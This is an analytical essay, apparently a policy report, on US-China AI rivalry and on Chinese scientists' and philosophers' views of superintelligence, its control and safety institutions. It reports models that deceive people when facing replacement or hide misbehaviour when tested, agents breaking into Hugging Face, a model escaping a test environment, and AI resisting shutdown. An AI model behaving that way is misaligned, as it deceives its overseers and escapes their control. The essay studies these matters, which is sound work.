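The containment objection has much better evidence, starting with Amodei's own words about the lead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026), Anthropic published a policy paper on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, arguing that the United States could lock in an advantage through 2028 if it closed loopholes in its restrictions. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that assuming very fast progress lets the company use a sense of emergency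 for its own purposes. It adds that the restrictions look worse if AI takes more than a decade to have a major effect, because they may push China to build its own advanced chips.

Chinese writers had been making this objection all summer. In June, Wang and Zhang's *China Daily* opinion piece, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026), complained of Cold War tactics after the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreigners from two advanced models. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, said that three successive American administrations had treated China as their most important competitor in AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) offered a commercial motive, citing an estimate that Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much to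 use as comparable OpenAI models and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. Karpf has a similar suspicion, but he is worried about the power of American companies rather than how China is treated.

None of this shows that Amodei's concern about safety is a pretext. He argues that the lead gives time for safety work, while *Global Times* calls safety an excuse for keeping it. He would support chip controls in either case, so his support doesn't show which account is right.

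Some other evidence suggests he is sincere. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators before anyone else had agreed to, and Americans who do want to hold China back attacked the plan. In an earlier report, Anthropic had also considered a pause in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, under the same conditions and with verification. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance concluded that such a pause would need both the United States and China. A joint pause is harder to describe as containment than the September plan, which starts with the democracies.

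On a recent trip to Washington, Qian, a researcher at GovAI, heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could safely slow down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans keep finding new reasons to feel threatened, such as China's electricity supply, although more power can't make up for missing advanced chips. If no lead ever feels safe, she argues, China will face export controls without ever getting the slowdown, even if everyone in Washington is sincere.

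*China Daily* made the legitimacy objection most clearly, comparing the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The objection holds even if the Americans are honest, and it is stronger if the danger is real, because an AI system that escaped in Hangzhou would matter as much as one that escaped in San Francisco.

The objection applies to only part of Amodei's plan. Americans don't need Beijing's permission to put evaluators inside American companies, just as Chinese regulators didn't ask Washington before they issued guidelines for AI agents. Amodei does want China to join eventually. The fair complaint is that by the time China is invited, others may have already decided what counts as safe and who checks it.

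More evidence that AI is dangerous would address only the charge of fearmongering, because the three objections are independent. To address the other two, Washington would have to offer China an early say in the rules, and probably a concession on chips, in return for limits that both sides could verify. If Beijing refused such an offer, its complaints about containment would look more like an excuse.

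Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at the National Security Council under President Biden, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith. He says in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) that American experts focused on safety in earlier talks, while the Chinese side focused on export controls. He takes this as proof that China mainly wants to catch up. He may be right, but a government that sees the controls as the main source of conflict over AI would also have focused on them.

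### Who gets to define the risk?

The most developed Chinese argument about motives appeared a year before Amodei's essay, in Dong (2025), *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* Dong, who writes for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), observes that leading scientists and policymakers meet, agree that AI could threaten humanity, sign declarations and go back to competing. Dong asks why even survival can't unite people if the threat is truly existential, and answers that defining AI risk has itself become a field of international competition.

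Nuclear weapons have effects that anyone can measure, such as blast and radiation. Dong calls AI a "blank canvas" by comparison, because nobody can prove to everyone else whether the greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Each player can therefore promote the definition that suits it:

- The United States talks about existential risks from "frontier models", which makes Silicon Valley companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.
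- Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can build on its experience of regulating data.
- China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance of the rules.

Dong says that companies do the same by choosing safety tests that favour their own methods, and that computer scientists, philosophers and economists do it by each warning of the danger their own profession studies. Dong thinks people now choose the story about risk first and work out the technical threats afterwards.

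Dong says that the dangers are still real and that countries still need solid research and safeguards. Unlike the September editorials, the essay also treats China's slogan as a strategic choice like the others. Instead of one worldwide agreement, Dong recommends "competitive governance laboratories", in which different systems of rules are tested in practice and each can borrow from the others.

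Dong is persuasive about why countries emphasise different risks, but cooperation can fail without a contest over definitions. Even if both governments believed that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, each would lose by slowing down alone, because the other side would get the more powerful system and the danger would remain. If neither can check the other's work, both have a reason to carry on. Sacks used this argument when he said that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The United States and the Soviet Union likewise built enormous nuclear arsenals even though both knew what the weapons could do.

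The Cold War arms race also lends some support to Dong's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit missiles partly because they could count them, whereas an AI model's capabilities are much harder to measure.

There is also more evidence about AI risks than there was in September 2025. Since then OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and a Chinese model has got past a British test environment. Investigators can examine such events whatever their government calls them. Wang Lihong's list of worrying behaviour could appear in an American safety report. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". On that view, Dong's argument applies to the framing and priorities but not to the underlying facts.

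Competing systems of rules are also a poor answer to the worst risks. If Europe regulates deepfakes badly, Europeans suffer most and other countries can learn from the mistake, but they may not get that chance if one country's rules let an AI system escape human control. Dong's proposal suits dangers that the world can survive when one country gets its rules wrong. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously will want at least some shared rules.

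### From guardrails to a dialogue with two names

Xi and Trump met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments described the AI part of the talks differently each time.

| Meeting | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Possible work on "guardrails", and a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" |
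| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, and moderate regulation that both leaders want | More communication and coordination on AI safety risks, with AI always under human control |

After the May meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When they asked which ones, he mentioned "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". In The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, Guo Jiakun says the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments, but he is no clearer than Trump about what it would cover.

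By September, Trump had publicly turned against AI guardrails. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). China's account doesn't quite support that second claim. According to that account, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Officials had by then held a first round of that dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

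On 26 September both governments announced the incident channel and a further AI dialogue in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing politely avoided adopting the American term. According to Reuters, it said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

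The difference in names matters less than it seems to. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and he uses the new name for AI in general. Officials at a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could therefore discuss only chatbots and stolen passwords. Keyword counts will now show the term far more often in American government texts than before September 2026, even though officials are discussing the same subjects.

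Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said it led by a year or more. So the two sides agreed in September to talk and to tell each other about incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. The announcements didn't include shared tests, limits on capability or a way to verify what either country's laboratories were doing.

AI guardrails came up again in November, around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That same week he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he meant national rules or a private arrangement with Xi, but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account in Global Times'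 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination on safety and repeated his July demand for human control. Neither Xi's request nor Trump's interview commits either country to a particular rule.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said in the same interview that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second promise is much narrower, because armies make many small decisions that never amount to a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither government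 had explained how the arrangement would work.

Xi and Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is much broader and much less precise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would then still be "involved" but would not affect the decision.

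Washington also strengthened the containment argument that week. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rules took effect on the 19th, the day Xi and Trump met. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Amodei's reasoning was similar, but he also called for a slowdown.

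Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. In her view, Chinese officials see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to". CNA's report from Shenzhen doesn't mention whether the AI dialogue planned for November had taken place.

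## What do Chinese scientists and philosophers say about superintelligence?

In 2021, a committee that advises China's Ministry of Science and Technology published official ethical norms with a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Its chair was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor and adviser to the State Council (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). In July 2026, Xi Jinping also said that AI must always remain under human control. His speechwriters may not have borrowed this from the committee, since the idea is a common one. But officials get many of their ideas about advanced AI from experts like Xue, who disagree about whether superintelligence is a danger, an opportunity or a distraction.

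### Could people control a superintelligence?

Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, has given some of the most explicit warnings. In 2023 he warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI, and signed an international statement that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Zeng gave his reasons in a discussion with Peng in *People's Daily* on 9 January 2026 about why people who are enthusiastic about AGI worry about superintelligence. He describes AGI as an information-processing tool that approaches or matches human intelligence. A superintelligence, he says, would exceed people in every respect and be close to a living being, with its own consciousness. People would struggle to understand its thoughts, let alone control them. Because it would be so capable, even a slight difference between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe.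 It would also have learned from the internet, which is full of examples of people behaving badly.

Zeng cites experiments in which today's language models deceived people when they faced replacement, or hid misbehaviour when they recognised a test. Models are usually taught values by having people rate their answers and training them on the ratings, and he expects this method to fail with a superintelligence. In the long term, he hopes such a system would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself.

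Nobody knows how to make a machine altruistic, as this remedy requires, or how to confirm that it is. A system that can hide misbehaviour during a test could presumably fake altruism too. Zeng also makes his case easier to dismiss by including consciousness in his definition of superintelligence. Some writers in the Party theory press think machines can't be conscious, and anyone who shares that view may reject his whole argument, although the danger he describes doesn't depend on consciousness.

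A shortened English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), followed on 13 February. It leaves out the experiments on deception and shifts the extra responsibility for preventing reckless development from "developed countries" with advanced technology to "countries with advanced AI technologies". China officially considers itself a developing country, so the Chinese wording applies mainly to the West, while the English wording also covers China.

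Zeng was blunter at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026. According to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he said there is a constant risk that AI will replace people and drive them extinct, because people have not yet found a way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He also said that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, and that people should never let AI make their decisions.

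That conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a proof. Nobody can prove mathematically that a surgeon or an aircraft is safe either, and people rely on both after enough testing. Zeng needs a reason why testing is less reliable for AI, and his January point about models that behave differently during tests is a good one. His two remedies are harder to reconcile. In July he wanted AI to remain a tool that assists people, but the empathy and altruism he hoped for in January would matter little in a tool that never makes decisions.

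Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found its AI research group in 1978, thinks the problem lies in intelligence itself because, according to Logogram's account of his argument, people who want intelligent machines must give them some freedom and initiative, and so can't expect complete obedience. He says people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines should face restrictions. He has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which Logogram thinks he probably means long-term goals and the ability to plan strategically.

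Zhang may be conflating the freedom to choose methods with the freedom to choose goals. A taxi driver chooses the route but not the destination, and an AI system could likewise choose its methods while people set its goals. This distinction only partly answers him, because a system with a harmless goal can still choose a harmful method, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Zhang's technical solution is a "third generation" of AI that would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. He says the first generation followed hand-written rules and was too rigid, while the second learns from data and people can neither explain nor reliably control it. Today's leading models still belong mostly to the second generation. In the meantime, he wants laws against deliberate misuse, and in 2023 he also called for thorough evaluation during design to prevent accidents.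 Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the risks. However, he was already doing so before ChatGPT drew wide attention to them.

### Should safety work speed up or AI slow down?

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has long been more hopeful. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevents people from building a "superbrain" that equals or surpasses the human one. He argued that engineers could copy the brain's functions in faster hardware, and that these machines could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. This was an early Chinese account of recursive self-improvement. Huang hoped the superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and help them go beyond their physical limits, but admitted it wasn't clear "whether we'll encounter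 angels or devils".

In 2021 Huang and six colleagues published a paper that traced the security risks of AGI to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a "consciousness" that people can't control. Logogram finds the paper muddled, because the researchers recommend giving AGI a human-like consciousness but elsewhere treat consciousness as the cause of its escape. They also propose evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then call this extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

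Huang's views on speed are also hard to reconcile. He signed the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. In a mid-2025 interview, he said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He didn't disown the letter, and even claimed it was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other important models in the meantime.

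The comparison to a spear and shield makes sense for cyberattacks, because defenders can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers reach them. It makes less sense for a system that might itself become the attacker, because the defence would have to work before anyone had seen the threat. Huang wants as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but doubts that this is realistic. His own academy has not been a major producer of safety research. He may have thought there was plenty of time, because in 2024 he still expected it to take about 20 years for AI to do everything people can do.

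Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Logogram credits with some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, following a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. He thinks the actual line is much too flat because developers put far more work into capability than into safety.

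The law expresses a sensible priority, but nobody can measure whether a laboratory is obeying it, because capability and safety have no common unit. Doubling the scale on one axis makes a 45-degree line steeper or flatter even though the AI hasn't changed.

In a paper from around late 2024, Zhou and his colleagues arranged safety methods in three layers. The lowest gives a model roughly the right behaviour, the middle lets people inspect the model and intervene, and in the highest the model reflects on its own values and actions. Logogram objects that some of the methods are still research goals. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which means understanding how a model works inside. Nobody can yet do that well enough to guarantee the safety of a very capable system.

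Zhou has since said that developers should move from making AI safe to making "safe AI", with safety built in from the start. His laboratory's main example is the model SafeWork-R1. Logogram found that the model was trained much like other leading models, so it doesn't yet demonstrate a different approach.

### Are today's models on the way to superintelligence?

Zhu Song-Chun, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks most companies are taking the wrong approach. In a January 2025 interview that CSET translated, he said China should not copy the American focus on large language models, which need huge amounts of data and computing power. He recommended trying several approaches at once, including models of human thinking and methods that learn from little data.

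His own example is Tong Tong, a virtual child. According to Geopolitechs, Zhu told the state broadcaster CGTN that the agent began in a small room with toys on a table, where it learned to pick up, move and stack things. The researchers then gave it a three-bedroom flat, parents and grandparents, a younger brother and a place at a kindergarten. It now lives in a simulated town, where one of its tasks was to find out who was responsible for a cat by talking to residents.

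Zhu defines AGI as an agent that learns step by step, so a chatbot could pass every professional examination and still not count. But the models he dislikes already write working software, while Tong Tong has mostly shown what it can do in a simulated flat its makers designed, and that success may not carry over to a real one. Zhu may still be right that language models will reach a limit, but his complaint that companies use "AGI" to attract money also helps the case for funding his own institute.

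Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, also rejects the idea that AI will progress smoothly from narrow AI to general AI and on to superintelligence. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), he compares AI's development to a rock that has cracks but has not completely split. One crack appears when AI changes from a tool into an agent, and another when a superintelligent agent becomes a subject with knowledge of its own. The third concerns what it means for humans and machines to exist.

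If Yang is right, a developer who has tested ten generations of AI tools may have learned little about how the first superintelligence will behave. An engineer could answer that these cracks exist only in how people describe the technology, since developers can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and more training.

Some Chinese scholars think superintelligence is mainly a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), Yang agrees that industry is using the media to build a fantasy and that this does harm. But he thinks dwelling on it leads the discussion astray, because superintelligence might help solve philosophical problems about existence that people have not solved. His reply depends on superintelligence being possible, which critics who see it as a sales pitch will doubt.

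### Philosophers' remedies

In a 2018 essay, years before ChatGPT, Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argued for taking superintelligence seriously. Ding summarises the essay in *The Bostrom of China?*. Zhao's near-term worries are self-driving cars, unemployment, people becoming estranged from one another, and AI weapons. He treats superintelligence separately, as an existential risk, and sets conditions for surviving it.

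One condition is practically limitless energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines need not compete for resources. Another is a device that destroys an AI system if it tries to change its own program. The third is a new world order based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea that Zhao has developed into a theory of politics for the whole world instead of for separate states.

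A world order of this kind might cover a gap in the other two conditions by giving everyone the same rules, because a self-destruct device protects nobody from a rival's AI system built without one. But building such an order is probably harder than solving any of the technical problems, and superintelligence might arrive first. In September 2026 the United States and China couldn't even agree on a name for their talks on AI. Smaller countries may also wonder who would run a world order that takes its name from imperial China. Abundant energy would remove only one cause of conflict, since a superintelligence might also resist human interference.

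In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang Qingfeng tries to clarify the debate. He notes that philosophers talk about an "existential problem", social scientists about "ontological risk" and natural scientists about "catastrophic risk". These terms are easy to confuse in translation because the Chinese word for "ontology" (存在论) contains the word for "existence". A Chinese philosopher who writes about existence and AI may be asking what a human being is rather than whether humans will survive.

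Yang then reviews several ways to deal with a dangerous superintelligence.

| Proposal | How it is meant to work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Scientist AI" | Yoshua Bengio's idea of an AI that explains the world without acting in it | Critics think it too idealistic |
| Superalignment | Giving human values to systems smarter than people | The weaker party has to control the stronger one |
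| Synthetic data | Feeding models AI-generated data so that they get worse and superintelligence comes later | Experts dispute it |
| Distillation | Using data distillation to weaken a superintelligence | Developers normally use distillation to make cheap copies of strong models, so it could spread their abilities |
| "Gödel bomb" | A philosophical thought experiment, apparently Zhao's self-destruct device | Its inventor has given it up |

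Yang proposes that a superintelligence should treat "humans as ends" as its highest principle. Such a system would shut down if people ordered it to, without trying to talk them out of the order or copying itself to survive.

The phrase recalls Immanuel Kant, who argued that one must never treat people merely as means. But Kant's principle doesn't clearly lead to Yang's rule. An AI that ran a hospital and cared about its patients might have good reason to question a sudden order to shut down. Giving people honest reasons to change their minds also seems respectful. Yang could reply that no one should trust the arguments of a system that benefits from winning them. Even then, his principle describes how a safe superintelligence would behave but gives developers no method for building one.

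### Is superintelligence the wrong worry?

Other Chinese scholars are more concerned about who owns AI and who loses work because of it. Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, wrote in September 2025 that Americans pursue AI the way a Daoist pursues immortality. In *China's AI Strategy*, he says they expect a large model to reach sudden enlightenment at the "singularity", improve itself faster and faster, and give its owner overwhelming power. He says they hope to beat China this way and fear that China will get there first. Di thinks China has chosen a more practical path, with specialised systems that bring returns now. He compares the American AI boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s.

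The contrast fits official Chinese targets fairly well, but it leaves out Chinese founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng who want AGI as much as their American rivals do. In her introduction to the translation, Rebecca Arcesati adds that Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems is "no less messianic", and that China may have its own AI bubble.

Di is optimistic about Chinese industry but much less so about society. He thinks AI could bring the abundance that Marx expected under communism, or divide people into those who control AI and those controlled by it. Employment could become a privilege instead of a right, and social conflict could grow. He expects the countries with the most adaptable institutions to cope best. He also urges China to spread its AI through developing countries as fast as possible, with subsidies and at a loss if necessary. If he is right about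 jobs, this policy would cause unemployment in countries less able to deal with it.

Chinese Marxists have made a broader attack on accelerationism, the view that society should speed up technological change instead of restraining it. The legal scholar Ji Weidong traces the idea to a 1967 science fiction novel and the academic term to the British scholar Benjamin Noys, who introduced it in 2008. In Ji, Sun and Sun (2026), *AI治理新視野*, Ji contrasts accelerationists with scholars who want strict regulation of research. He thinks accelerationists recognise AI's dangers but have unusual ideas for dealing with them.

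Lu Zhoulai, a professor at the National Innovation Institute (国家创新研究院), gave a detailed Marxist critique of technological accelerationism in a lecture published in June 2026. Lu (2026), *技术加速主义不是资本主义未来的答案，而是问题本身*, starts with the left-wing accelerationists of 2013, who wanted technology to develop so fast that capitalism could no longer contain it. Lu says the American right took over the idea from 2018 and turned it into a plan to rescue capitalism from slow growth.

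The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw capitalism as renewing itself through "creative destruction", in which new technologies ruin old firms but open up new growth. Lu thinks this renewal will fail with AI. He says earlier technological revolutions left time for laws and institutions to adapt, and eventually spread their benefits. With AI, he argues, a few American companies gained control of the models, data and computing power within years, while workers' share of income kept shrinking. Companies then produce more than people can afford to buy, a result Lu calls "ghost GDP". He suggests that AI may be capitalism's last technological revolution. He dismisses a universal basic income as false socialism because it would leave the machines with their present owners.

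Much of this diagnosis could apply to China, where private companies also build many of the leading models and office workers also fear for their jobs. Lu answers that the Chinese state directs technology towards industrial upgrading and social stability, and has more non-market tools to deal with the damage. But the state also wants AI devices and agents to reach 90% adoption by 2030, which could leave institutions little time to adapt. Lu also claims that for every new AI job in the United States, several dozen traditional ones disappear, which would need very strong evidence.

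Lu criticizes capitalism rather than superintelligence. He argues that the harm comes from AI's owners, so it can occur even if the AI is obedient. Public ownership might prevent that harm, but if Zeng is right, it would not protect anyone from an AI that had escaped its owners' control.

Similar criticism has appeared for several years. Cowhig (2026) translated a Marxist critique of accelerationism from 2023, and China Policy's *'accelerationism'* summarises Chinese researchers who accuse the movement of elitism and of ignoring capitalist relations of production. Those researchers don't want China to slow down, but recommend original research on the hardest scientific problems, guided by human needs instead of profit.

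### How experts reach policymakers

Chinese academics are one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach the leadership, according to Singer and colleagues. They bring technical knowledge and foreign contacts, and some advise senior leaders directly. The experts discussed here have very different links to the state:

| Expert | Link to the state |
|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Adviser to the State Council; former chair of a science ministry advisory body |
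| Zeng Yi | Member of a national committee on AI governance; head of an AI safety institute for Beijing |
| Di Dongsheng | Frequent exchanges with officials from the main economic planner and several ministries |
| Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen | Heads of state-backed laboratories |
| Zhang Bo | Former expert on robots for a national technology programme |

Zhao Tingyang works for a state academy, but it isn't clear whether he advises officials. Yang Qingfeng has at least tried to reach officials. In July 2026 he and his colleagues wrote *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence, for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of the report's expert advisers came from the China Electronics Standardization Institute.

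The China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025, is the best-documented attempt to turn expert concern into an institution. It calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. Singer and colleagues traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

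China's move towards an AI safety institute began with contacts abroad. In 2023 Chinese scientists signed international statements on extreme AI risks, and China signed a declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, where Britain and the United States announced their own AI safety institutes. In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. The following month, Party leaders set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks they meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become China's institute, and some claimed on their websites to represent it.

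The government accepted a network of existing bodies instead of choosing between them. The network includes Tsinghua, Huang's academy, Zhou's laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Besides Xue and Zeng, the best-known people behind it are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner whose work Xi has praised in a public letter. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, Yao said that AI was like a new species far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

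As of June 2025, the association had none of the resources that seem necessary to act on this warning. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, whereas the Chinese association appeared to have no budget, research team or staff of its own. Some of its members tested AI models, but the association did not. Its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English.

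It was set up mainly to speak to foreigners, and its wording sometimes depends on the audience. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. The English version of a proposal distributed at the launch calls for scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems. A threshold is a much firmer commitment because it establishes in advance when someone has to act.

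Singer and colleagues think the founders are genuinely worried about catastrophe but the government supported them mostly to gain a place in international discussions. They call the group's position a minority one in Chinese AI policy. They suggest the group may have influenced Xi's April 2025 remarks on "unprecedented risks". That is plausible, though Xi's staff could have found the same warnings in foreign news reports.

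### How common are these views?

The fame of Yao or Zeng shows that their views are acceptable and that some officials want to hear them, but not how many other scientists agree. Newspapers and conferences choose people with something striking to say, so they rarely feature researchers who think superintelligence is too distant to discuss.

The closest thing to a survey of Chinese AI researchers is now more than five years old. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 responses collected from May to July 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. It defines strong AI as including both AGI and superintelligence. About 29% of respondents, roughly 300 people, were AI scholars or developers. About 63 respondents, some of them in that group, held honours from Chinese AI and computing associations.

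| Statement about strong AI | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| It should be developed | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68.4% | 72.1% |
| It can coexist harmoniously with humans | 68.5% | 69.4% |

If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of respondents thought that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should still build it, because the shares holding each view, 77.1% and 68.4%, add up to 145.5%. Many of them expected higher productivity and a more convenient life. Zeng's concern about existential risk was therefore common in this sample, but the results don't suggest that most respondents thought development should stop.

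The small differences between the columns mean very little. There were about 60 honoured experts, so each one counts for more than one and a half percentage points, and two or three people account for the gap on existential risk. Among all respondents, those who worked in AI were less likely to see an existential risk than those who didn't.

The question about risk is also too imprecise, since someone could answer yes whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. And because the definition combines AGI with superintelligence, we can't tell from the answers which of the two people feared.

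Respondents chose 2050 more often than any other date for the arrival of strong AI. Zeng and Sun add the "after 2120" answers to those for all earlier dates, get 89%, and conclude that Chinese experts expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts do. But "after 2120" has no end date, so the 89% includes everyone who gave any date and can't show that Chinese experts expected a later arrival.

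The honoured experts also had modest expectations for the near future. When Zeng and Sun asked which animal's level autonomous AI could reach by 2030, about 21% chose the fruit fly, 16% the rat and fewer than 5% human beings. Many of the experts have probably changed their minds since.

The sample is another weakness. Anyone with a smartphone could answer, and the researchers shared the questionnaire with their own WeChat contacts, so people interested in Zeng's work were probably more likely to take part. Two years later, his institutes also ran an open online survey about the pause letter, described in CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). A better survey would randomly select researchers who have published Chinese AI papers and ask them for probabilities.

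*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* surveyed students at elite Chinese universities, who ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This is compatible with Zeng and Sun's results because they asked whether strong AI poses a risk at all, not how it compares with other threats. The same person could say that it does and still rank it last.

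## What do the builders of Chinese AI models expect?

On 11 July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), told his staff in a letter that the road from AGI to superintelligence was already open and that the trend was irreversible. The letter, *巨浪已来* ("The giant wave has arrived"), appeared in the press the same day.

Other writers describe a much more practical industry. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of an "elusive AGI finish line" with Chinese companies that deploy "good enough" AI. Zhipu both pursues AGI and sells programming tools and access to its models, a business that was bringing in 1.7 billion yuan a year by March 2026.

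### Zhipu's plan for AI that trains itself

In a letter to staff on 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong, Tang wrote that nobody, including Zhipu, could define AGI exactly or say how to reach it. By July he was defining it as the combined intelligence of all humanity, rather than the wisdom of one genius. He wrote that the only test is whether a system can create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

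On the way there, he expects AI to carry out tasks that last weeks, months or years, groups of agents to run around the clock without supervision, and AI to improve itself. After that, he thinks AI will begin to learn what "I" means, then touch on human emotions and eventually consciousness.

Tang borrows one of his arguments from a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). In its scenario, no single model ever becomes more capable than a person, but the number of human-level systems that the world's computers can run grows tenfold each year. Tang says the report puts their number at 100 million after five years, which implies about 1,000 at the start. These systems could think much faster than people and copy each other's experience freely, so together they would amount to a superintelligence.

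The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on how well the copies cooperate. A hundred million systems built on the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, and if one of them can't answer a question, the others may not be able to either.

Tang's "Touch High" plan commits Zhipu to work towards AGI for two years rather than seek quick commercial returns. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* quotes his closing line as "Anything short of the summit is failure." One of the plan's four parts is "Fully Self Training". Tang thinks developers will soon run out of good human-written data, so he wants AI to generate its own and to learn by competing against itself. He also wants to let the system rewrite its own code inside a secure test environment, so that human engineers no longer limit how fast it develops.

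On 17 September Tang announced a first result on X, as 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) reported. He said that within two weeks a Zhipu model had tripled the throughput of the cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips that runs it. According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), Tang said Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed.

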